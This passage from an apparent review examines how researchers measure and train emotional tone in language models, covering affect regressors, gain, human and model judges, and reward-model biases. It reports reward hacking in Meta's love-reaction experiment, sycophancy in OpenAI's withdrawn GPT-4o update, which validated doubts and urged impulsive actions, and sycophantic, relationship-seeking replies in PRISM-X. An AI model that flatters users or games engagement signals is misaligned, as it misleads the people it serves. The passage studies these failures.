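Here *x* stands for the human ratings and *y* for the regressor's. Their covariance is *s*_xy, their variances are *s*_x² and *s*_y², and the bars mark averages. The coefficient is 1 only if the two sets of ratings are identical. The regressor scored 0.79 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, so its arousal ratings are much less reliable. Kim and Khalid acknowledge that some of the instability they found in arousal may be measurement noise.

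Even the figure for valence doesn't show what kind of error the regressor makes. If it reported only half of each sentence's distance from the average, the coefficient would be 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, almost the same as the figure that Kim and Khalid report. Random errors could produce a similar value, but they tend to average out over many replies, whereas a regressor that compresses the scale makes all strong emotion look mild.

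The scores may be somewhat compressed, because EmoBank contains mostly neutral sentences and a regressor trained on few extreme examples tends to predict few extreme values. One model reply that begins "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough in autism research!" received a valence of only 0.37 on a scale that extends to 1. It is unclear what an ordinary reply would have to contain to score that high.

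### Gain

With a regressor, researchers can ask a model for a given strength of emotion and check whether it delivers. Kim and Khalid take a fixed set of prompts, request a series of values on one scale while holding the other at 0, and measure each reply. The gain is the slope of the measured values against the requested ones, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{\sum_{t \in G} (t - \bar{t})\,\big(\hat{a}(x,t) - \bar{a}(x)\big)}{\sum_{t \in G} (t - \bar{t})^2}$$

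*X* is the set of |*X*| prompts, and *G* is the set of requested values *t*, whose average is *t̄*. The measured affect of the reply to prompt *x* at request *t* is *â*(*x*, *t*), and *ā*(*x*) is its average over all requests for that prompt. The gain is 1 if the measured affect changes exactly as much as requested, and 0 if the model ignores the request.

Suppose a single prompt is given with requests of −1, 0 and +1, and the replies measure −0.30, −0.05 and 0.22. The average request is 0 and the average reply is about −0.043. The numerator is (−1)(−0.257) + (0)(−0.007) + (1)(0.263) = 0.52, and the denominator is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The gain is 0.52/2 = 0.26, so the replies shifted about a quarter as much as requested.

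The correlation between the same requests and replies is above 0.99. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its steepness. The two quantities have a simple relationship:

$$\text{gain} = r \times \frac{s_a}{s_t}$$

*r* is the correlation for one prompt, and *s*_a and *s*_t are the standard deviations of the measured and requested values. In the example, *s*_a is about 0.26 and *s*_t is 1. If the measured values were a tenth as large, at −0.030, −0.005 and 0.022, the correlation would stay the same but the gain would fall to 0.026. Reporting only correlation could therefore make a model whose tone barely changes look excellent at following emotional instructions. Kim and Khalid found a high correlation with a low gain in a DPO-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a correlation of 0.94 and a valence gain of 0.26.

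Gain does not detect a constant shift in tone. If requests of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 produce −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, the gain is exactly 1, although every reply is 0.2 more pleasant than requested. Kim and Khalid therefore also report the average size of the error for extreme requests. In the worked example, the errors at −1 and +1 are 0.70 and 0.78, an average of 0.74. An average over prompts can also hide the fact that the model follows the request fully on some prompts while the request has no effect on others.

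A scorer that compresses its range also lowers the measured gain. If it halves every departure from neutral, a model that follows each request perfectly gets a gain of 0.5. Gain can also be measured only when someone requests a specific value. The person struggling with a eulogy doesn't ask for a valence of −0.2, and a model with perfect gain might still be unable to infer a suitable value.

### One scorer for training and testing

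Kim and Khalid used the same regressor to choose the preferred reply in each training pair and to measure the outcome. This is risky because the model can learn the regressor's mistakes. Suppose a regressor overrates the arousal conveyed by exclamation marks. When it ranks 16 candidate replies to a request for excitement, the ones with the most exclamation marks tend to rank highest, and the model learns to add more. The regressor then gives the model's replies higher arousal scores, even if readers notice only the extra punctuation.

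Kim and Khalid also scored the replies with a second regressor, built on a different model, and found the same shortfall in intensity, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one network. But EmoBank was the only corpus in the study, so both regressors may share its gaps. Kim and Khalid ran no study with human readers, and they say the link between gain and what people perceive is still unproven.

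### Averages, variance and distributions

Researchers often have no requested value to compare a score with, so they compare groups of scores instead. Pagan and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the scores from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They applied it to each of Empath's 194 categories and corrected for the number of tests, because a 5% threshold would otherwise produce about ten false positives.

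The test can miss large differences in spread. If half of people's replies have a valence of −0.6 and half +0.6, a model whose replies all score 0 ranks above the first half and below the second, so the test detects no difference. A distance between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, would detect it. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the scores in one set have to move to match the other. For two samples of equal size, researchers can sort both and average the gaps between scores of the same rank. In this example the distance is 0.6.

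However, sorting the scores discards the link between each reply and its message. The following invented example shows what this can hide.

| Message | Suitable valence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father has died | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A job application has failed | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| An exam has gone well | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| A child has been born | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

All three columns of scores average 0.2. Model A's scores have the same variance as those of the suitable replies, 0.16, and their Wasserstein distance from them is 0. Model A therefore matches the suitable replies perfectly on these measures, even though it congratulates bereaved people and commiserates with new parents. Model B answers every message in the same tone, so its scores have a variance of 0 and a distance of 0.4. But when each reply is compared with the suitable one for the same message, Model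 A is off by 0.8 on average and Model B by only 0.4.

Low variance isn't always a fault either. Someone who asks about the deadline for registering a death may want only the date, and a model that answers a hundred such questions in a flat, neutral tone could be right every time. So a rise in emotional variety or a shift in average sentiment after preference fine-tuning isn't evidence of better attunement unless someone has also judged what each message called for. Even the correct valence is only a minimum requirement, because the uniformly warm reply to the funeral message could have the same valence as the fitted one while ignoring the speech.

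### What human raters measure

People can rate a reply against the message it answers, usually on a scale. The ratings depend on what the researchers ask and whom they ask. Perceived empathy, the impression that a reply shows understanding and care for the reader, can occur without usefulness, and vice versa. A useful reply helps the reader, for instance by giving correct information or making a problem easier to handle.

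The two ratings often rise together. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) studied support for people facing verbal harassment. Participants felt more heard after reading a language model's replies than after reading human experts' replies (5.43 against 4.15), and also more able to cope (5.45 against 3.83). The model's replies may therefore have done more than sound kind. But participants reported how able to cope they felt just after reading, and only a later follow-up could show whether they did cope better.

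*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measures important differences between replies that helpfulness ratings miss. The released assistant GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice. It replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers scored how far each reply soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation (reframing), or endorsed the writer's account of events and who was to blame. Both roles increased soothing. The friend role also increased endorsement and reduced reframing, while the therapist role did the opposite.

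Untrained raters found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful. When the researchers asked them directly about endorsement, their majority vote caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. The study covered only first replies and didn't follow the people who wrote the posts, so whether endorsement worsened their distress is unknown. The study does show that replies with clearly different content can get similar ratings if they are equally soothing.

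Ratings of single replies also can't show that a model answers everyone in the same way. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. Raters gave three language models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for human writers with a background in psychology. The researchers also marked which of ten tactics each part of a reply used, such as paraphrasing or giving advice, and searched for recurring sequences of tactics.

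One short pattern appeared in 88 to 92% of each model's replies and in 61% of the human ones. It starts with an optional expression of feeling, followed by a run of paraphrase and validation, sometimes more feeling or encouragement, and then a run of advice, information and paraphrase. Replies that follow this pattern can still differ in how well they fit their readers, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models failed to tailor their replies.

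The raters are also often not the people who needed help. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, 13 of which found significantly higher empathy ratings for chatbots. According to the review, the studies relied on proxy raters. These raters may admire a warm reply that a frightened patient would find evasive.

### The effect of a label

Ratings also depend on who people believe wrote a reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote responses to participants' emotional situations, and the researchers attributed these responses to either a person or an AI. Participants rated the responses as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The effect came mainly from responses that emphasised shared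 feeling and care.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both the actual and the stated author of medical advice. They took 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT, and asked each of 1,454 participants to read one answer while imagining that they were the patient. ChatGPT's answers scored 3.65 out of 5 for empathy when labeled as a physician's and 3.30 when labeled as a chatbot's. The physicians' answers scored 2.58 and 2.33, respectively. Both the actual author and the label therefore affected the scores, but the actual author had the larger effect.

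Participants in this study also rated the quality of the information in ChatGPT's answers, which averaged 4.19 when they thought a physician had written the answers and 3.94 when they thought a chatbot had. The label cannot change the information in an answer, so quality ratings partly reflect a general impression of the reply and its source. A warm tone probably affects these ratings in the same way, which makes it harder to separate usefulness from perceived empathy by asking about both. The study also excluded answers that asked the patient for more information, although asking a question is sometimes the most attentive response.

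Label effects don't appear in every experiment. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants to rate relationship advice from people and from GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any rating. But 288 of the 931 original participants had failed to recall their instructions correctly, so the researchers repeated the label on every page in the second experiment. There, a human label raised ratings of overall quality from 3.60 to 3.91 and of emotional empathy, the sense that the author shares the reader's feelings, from 3.08 to 3.41. Ratings of how well the author understood the reader's emotions and wanted to help did not change significantly.

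These results are fairly reassuring for comparing one model before and after training. Neither Ruben and colleagues nor Festor and colleagues found that the label significantly changed the difference in scores between human and machine replies. If raters see both versions of a model under the same label, or under none, any effect of the label should be similar for both. Ratings are less useful for predicting what people will do. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people tend to prefer empathy from a human, even though they sometimes rate the AI version higher.

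### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies give a language model the message, the reply and a set of questions, and use its answers as scores. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares such model judges with people. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions, 15 from three published schemes and six from a scheme the paper introduces. Its questions cover, for example, how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice.

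Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

*O*_ij is the share of conversations to which one rater gave score *i* and the other score *j*, and *E*_ij is the share expected if the two raters' scores were unrelated. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the formula squares the difference between scores, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

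The median kappa over the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for the main analysis, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but the values for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.) The comparison slightly favors the model, because each expert was compared with another individual expert, whereas Gemini was compared with the median of all three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one person's.

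The medians also obscure Gemini's low agreement with experts on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, one of the most important faults for a test of tone to catch. Pairs of experts agreed at 0.35 to 0.51 on this question, but Gemini agreed with them at only 0.17. Its agreement with the experts was much higher, at 0.86, on behaviour with visible signs, such as asking questions.

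All the supporters in these conversations were human, so the result may not hold for replies from a preference-tuned model. Chi and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They found that two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed substantially with clinically trained raters on GPT-5.6's replies. For each of nine specific behaviours, the judges answered whether it was present and then how strong it was. These answers are easier to check than a single empathy score.

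Experts' ratings can also differ from those of the person who received the reply. The people seeking support rated the replies themselves on six of Kumar and colleagues' questions. Their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the crowdworkers and the support seekers inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike. Still, a model judge that reproduces expert ratings measures skill as experts define it, and may be a poor guide to whether a reader felt understood.

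The choice of judge can substantially change a study's results. In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SFT and then DPO to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be more empathetic. They then asked a judge whether the tuned model's replies were more empathetic than the original model's. With the simplest rewriting prompt, the tuned model won 64.8% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 98.0% when Gemini 2.0 Flash was.

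The two judges also gave opposite results on which training data worked better. When the rewriting prompt included a specific instruction to show more understanding of the other person's point of view, the win rate rose to 80.4% with GPT-4o as judge but fell to 96.4% with Gemini. Gemini's scores were so close to 100% that they left little room to distinguish the versions. Xie and colleagues collected no human ratings of the tuned models' replies, so it is unknown which judge's scores were closer to how readers would have rated them.

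## Which tone people and reward models favour

Preference judgements can improve a model's tone only as far as tone influences them. People may choose a reply for its accuracy or its length, and a reward model fitted to their choices can pick up any feature that the chosen replies share. Training then pushes the language model toward that feature, even if no one wanted it.

### Tone in people's choices

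HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains about 169,000 pairs of dialogues. The dialogues in a pair usually differ only in the assistant's last reply, and an annotator chose the better one. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used automatic tools to compare the tone of chosen and rejected dialogues and found almost no difference. "Joy" was the most common emotion label in both groups. The correlation with being chosen was about 0.017 for sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers.

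A correlation of 0.017 is small. If half the versions were wholly positive and half wholly negative, it would mean that 50.85% of the chosen versions were positive, compared with 49.15% of the rejected ones.

The annotators may still have considered tone. If they preferred the warmer reply for half of the messages and the plainer one for the other half, the correlation would be zero even if tone decided every choice. In one pair from the dataset, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. In the rejected reply, the assistant says it is glad that the user is enjoying the alcohol. In the chosen reply, it suggests that the user may be drinking to cope with stress and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness instead. A reward based on cheerfulness alone would probably favour the rejected reply.

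It is also unclear whether Oprea and Bâra scored only the final replies or the whole dialogues. Scoring whole dialogues would hide much of any difference in tone, because the dialogues in a pair share most of their text.

Another reason for the weak link may be the kind of question people ask chatbots. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o infer why people preferred the winning answer in 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. It inferred clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%, often giving more than one reason. Engagement, the closest to tone among the seven most common reasons, came up in 11% of cases and was most common in creative writing.

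Engineering and technology made up 27% of these conversations and health only 3.5%. Such data would give a reward model few examples like the message about the father's funeral. The reasons given for the original choices are GPT-4o's guesses. Fifty people who later read the questions and answers accepted these reasons more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing, because they had not made the choices themselves.

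### Positive words and the wording of the question

A reward model might favour positive language even if the people who supplied its training data barely did. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, as the complete reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared these scores with sentiment ratings from established word lists, including AFINN-111, which rates words from −5 to +5.

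Positive words received higher scores than negative ones. In eight of the ten models, a step from a mildly to a strongly positive word also changed the score more than an equal step among negative words.

Much of this result comes from the question, since "love" is a better answer to it than "massacres". When Christian and colleagues asked for the "best" thing instead of the greatest, the slope was steeper among positive words in nine of the ten models. When they asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher, and the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models. The scores therefore depended on the question, and the experiment is not evidence that the reward models favour cheerfulness in every situation.

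This also makes the result compatible with the near-zero correlation in HH-RLHF. The suitability of a one-word answer about the greatest thing ever depends mostly on its sentiment, but across thousands of ordinary conversations, positive language is sometimes suitable and sometimes tactless.

Developers normally ask annotators which reply is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suspect that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies. If so, a reward model might distinguish a kind reply from a slightly kinder one better than it distinguishes a tactless reply from a cruel one. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because it used single words rather than replies to people in distress.

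The ten reward models also differed considerably. One gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while another from the same developer gave high scores to "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". The choice of reward model could therefore affect a chatbot's tone even if the developer's aims stayed the same.

Common words also tended to receive higher scores. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, this tendency remained significant in five models for the "greatest" question, eight for "worst" and two for "best". In longer replies, a similar tendency could favour familiar phrasing over words chosen for a particular reader, although the researchers did not test this.

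### Flattery in controlled comparisons

Ordinary replies differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a reward model has responded to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

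Each pair started from a reply to a query. A language model rewrote the reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove that feature. These two rewrites formed the pair. Because both were rewritten, accidental effects of rewriting were less likely to explain a difference in their scores.

For sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 queries that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each feature, three people judged every one of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers compared these votes with the preferences of four open reward models and of three language models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

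Across all five features, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Random choice would conflict in 50%, so the models were only somewhat better than chance on these deliberately difficult pairs. They did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they conflicted with the majority in more than half of the pairs.

The language-model judges preferred the sycophantic reply in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. The reward models preferred it about as often as people did, but often in pairs where people preferred the other reply.

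Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to small imbalances in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one reply contained a list, annotators chose that reply 65.5% of the time. On the constructed pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified tendencies in the data. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated reply was marked as worse reduced the average conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%.

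Warmth itself is not one of the five features. The paper's example of a sycophantic rewrite agrees with the user and praises them effusively, calling their question insightful. The results therefore don't indicate how a reward model would score a sympathetic reply that disagrees with the user.

### Training on love reactions

Meta has tested a signal more closely related to warmth. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji, called a love reaction, to any reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive one. Users react to a single reply instead of comparing two, as they do in ordinary preference data.

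The researchers chose love reactions partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of replies that new users marked with a heart on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, so happier users may simply have been more likely both to leave hearts and to keep coming back.

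Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies received a love reaction. To give the reward model enough to learn from, the researchers assembled a million examples and raised that share to 10%. Each example contained the reply, the user's message and up to ten earlier turns. On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model gave a loved reply a higher score than an unloved one about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests.

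Users often left a heart when a conversation was ending, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. Many of the highest-scoring replies were warm farewells, including one that ended, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so a false reply could score as well as a true one if both were warm. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

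They then used it to train a chatbot, starting from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three versions in the experiment gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a separate safety reward, and differed only in the weight on love reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on love reward | Change in love reactions | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
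|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase corresponds to a rise from 100 to about 128 reactions per 100,000 replies, so nearly all replies still received none. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model that predicts annotators' judgements, so the decline doesn't directly measure what users thought.

The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier detected the change. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer replies cannot explain the extra hearts. The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone seems most likely to matter.

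However, both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. In one example, when a user says their day is going badly, the baseline reply ends by asking what is on their mind, whereas the higher-scoring reply adds that tough times are temporary and starts to list resources. In another case, the most heavily optimised version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. A person stuck on the first line of a eulogy might leave a heart on a loving farewell that doesn't help them write it.

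Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was supposed to measure. They saw repetitive farewells only at the higher weight, but "bye" still became nearly three times as common as before at the lower weight.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it to ChatGPT users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the update's sycophancy to several changes made together, including better use of the chatbot's memory of users, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

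The warning signs before release were mostly subjective. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' positive response.

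OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the withdrawn model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

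The updated model's replies were cheerful, but according to OpenAI it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Its affect therefore varied with the user's, which makes this kind of sycophancy easy to mistake for attunement. The update might have scored well on a test that checked only whether angry and happy users received different replies. Someone furious with a sibling about funeral arrangements might welcome a reply that echoed their anger, and later regret acting on that anger.

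This episode is weaker evidence about preference training than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no measurements that separate their effects, and called its explanation an early assessment. It still shows that a company can collect favourable user ratings for a tone that it soon afterwards considers harmful.

### PRISM-X

In another controlled experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people judged models trained on preference data they had earlier supplied. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had all taken part in PRISM, a 2023 project in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. They held their own conversations with the models, so they judged replies to messages they had written themselves. This avoids a problem in much of the research on empathy, where proxy raters judge replies to other people's messages.

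Each participant compared four models:

- The model called "Base" was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was already a released assistant with Meta's own preference tuning, so the experiment measures the effect of a further round.
- The pooled model was Base after DPO on the combined PRISM ratings.
- The personalised model used the same ratings but also learned ten vectors for each participant, which it placed before the participant's message.
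- The prompted model had no further training. It was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received a written description of the participant, containing either demographic details alone or also a summary of their preferences.

The personalised model's training loss combined two versions of the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(u) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(u_0)$$

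Here *u* is the participant's own vectors, *u*₀ is a generic set shared by everyone, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on *u*. The generic set lets the model answer people whose preferences it has never seen.

Participants completed four rounds in random order: one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had included all of these except the conversation about wellbeing.

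In each round, participants wrote an opening message, saw one reply from each model and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating each from 0 to 100. The researchers randomised the models' on-screen positions and hid their identities behind labels reassigned every round.

| Model | Chosen after first reply | Odds of being ranked first, relative to Base | Rating, relative to Base |
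|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 |

People clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to Base. They rated the personalised model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled model on the 100-point scale, so most of the benefit came from training on the preferences of many people. Participants also said they would pay $0.43 a week more for the personalised model than for Base, and $0.33 more for the pooled one, although nobody actually paid.

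The advantage did not differ significantly between the four kinds of conversation. Nor did a separate test find a significant difference between the wellbeing round and the other three. Participants therefore seem to have preferred the fine-tuned models in emotional conversations too, even though PRISM had no wellbeing category. (Some PRISM participants may still have talked about their feelings, for instance when discussing family.)

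This is good evidence that the preference transferred, but weaker evidence of attunement, meaning that the model learned to recognise what each person needed. Attunement could well produce an advantage in every kind of conversation, but so would a general change of style that most people enjoy. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at how the replies changed.

### Length and flattery in PRISM-X

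The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for Base and 262 for the prompted model. In the original PRISM project, the researchers had told the models to keep replies under 50 words to limit the influence of length, but the fine-tuned models still wrote longer replies.

Each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57, so the 49 extra characters in the fine-tuned models' replies would multiply the odds by about 1.25 (1.57^0.49). The observed odds were 1.31 times Base's for the pooled model and 1.46 times for the personalised one. On this rough calculation, length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage in first replies and more than half of the personalised model's.

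Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in their regressions. When they controlled for length, the differences between models shrank substantially. The personalised model remained significantly ahead of Base on all three measures of preference, but the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model was no longer significantly behind Base in first choices or rankings. Controlling for length may overcorrect, because longer replies can contain more useful content as well as more padding.

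GPT-5.4 also scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy covered excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Relationship-seeking included claiming shared experiences and presenting the chatbot as a friend. Specificity meant concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions. A regression estimated how each trait was related to participants' ratings, holding length and the other traits constant.

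| Trait | Difference in fine-tuned models | Rating points per unit of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No significant effect |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much each change might have contributed. Greater specificity corresponds to about 2.2 rating points, sycophancy to 1.1 and relationship-seeking to 0.7. Specificity would also help most with the eulogy, since a specific reply would deal with the speech as well as the loss. But sycophancy and relationship-seeking, both forms of ingratiation, together come to 1.8 points, nearly as much as specificity.

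These are associations, so they don't show that making a reply more sycophantic would raise its rating. They also depend on a single model, GPT-5.4, to judge what counts as sycophancy or specificity. Its scores were consistent when the researchers repeated the test, but they could still be wrong in the same way each time.

Sycophancy could also build up during a conversation. When a participant's message was more agreeable or flattering than usual, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, and a sycophantic reply tended to precede a more agreeable message from the participant. The participant's effect on the model was stronger. Participants seldom flattered the models, and 90% of their sycophancy scores were the lowest possible. Relationship-seeking showed the same two-way pattern.

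The ratings reflect how participants felt about conversations within a single session, which lasted 52 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues worry that people may reward traits in the short term that serve them badly over months of use, but their experiment did not follow anyone long enough to test this.

### Simulated users

Developers sometimes use a language model to simulate users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o imitate each participant, based on the person's demographic details and stated values and preferences. The simulated users held new conversations with the four models, and their overall ranking of the models matched that of the human participants.

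The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. They picked the participant's favourite model in 32.3% of rounds, compared with 25% for random guessing. Showing GPT-4o the participant's actual conversations raised this to 40.1%. A participant's own ratings identified the model they had ranked first 68.8% of the time. The simulated users were also strongly affected by order, ranking the first model in their prompt best in 44.9% of rounds and the last model best in 7.2%.

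Simulated users valued relationship-seeking less than people did, so preference data from them could produce a different tone. They were also a poor substitute for people in the round on emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied more than in any other round but the simulated ones remained very similar to one another. A model trained on the simulated conversations would have few examples of the differences between people that should affect its tone.

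## Training a model to respond with empathy

People who rated replies for PRISM-X could use any criteria they liked. Other researchers choose an emotional quality in advance and build the training data around it. An early experiment used happiness, which is simpler than empathy because a labeller can recognise it without considering what the situation calls for.

### Training for happiness

This was the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, in which GPT-2, a model that had learned only to predict text, was the starting point. After tuning on 5,000 choices of the happiest continuation, it beat the original model 88% of the time. That figure comes from 1,024 new passages of fiction, each decided by a majority of three labellers. (The paper's introduction gives 86%, which is the figure its results give for a separate task, vivid description.)

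More data hardly helped, as a model tuned on 20,000 choices won only 52% of comparisons against the one tuned on 5,000. A happy tone therefore seems easy to teach, even though two labellers judging it picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The source of the reward had a larger effect. The researchers also tuned a model on the scores of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and labellers preferred the model tuned on human choices in 77% of cases. In one passage, a character called Ailia looks up at a man named Gunnar and rises "as calmly as possible". One continuation from the model tuned on the classifier's scores begins "I love this. I love this whole room", which sounds more like a review than fiction. The model tuned on human choices had learned from the comparisons to keep the style of fiction.

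The fine-tuned model had not learned when happiness was suitable. In the police-station scene described earlier, somebody smiles in all three of the fine-tuned model's continuations, whereas the original model's include a demand to fight. The instructions asked labellers to choose the most positive and happy continuation, taking into account the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events. A labeller who chose a fearful continuation because it suited the scene would have done the task wrong.

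Such a change of tone required only a small shift at each token. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence from the original model at about 10, measured in natural logarithms. The tuned model therefore assigned a typical continuation *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability that the original model did. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

A programming error once pushed the model in the opposite direction by reversing the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty while the researchers were asleep. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only such text, even when the passage it was given was innocent. Its text remained fluent.

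### Four attempts at empathy

Four more recent projects aimed at empathy. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) trained a small model to conduct therapy sessions. In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions from people who care for relatives with dementia. Xie and colleagues tried to transfer GPT-4o's empathy to smaller models. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced preference judgements with the emotional state of a simulated user.

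| Study | Starting model | Training data | Scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahir | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50 synthetic therapy transcripts | Fine-tuned Mistral-Large | Empathy rose from 5.45 to 5.76 with a preference method and fell to 4.72 with SFT |
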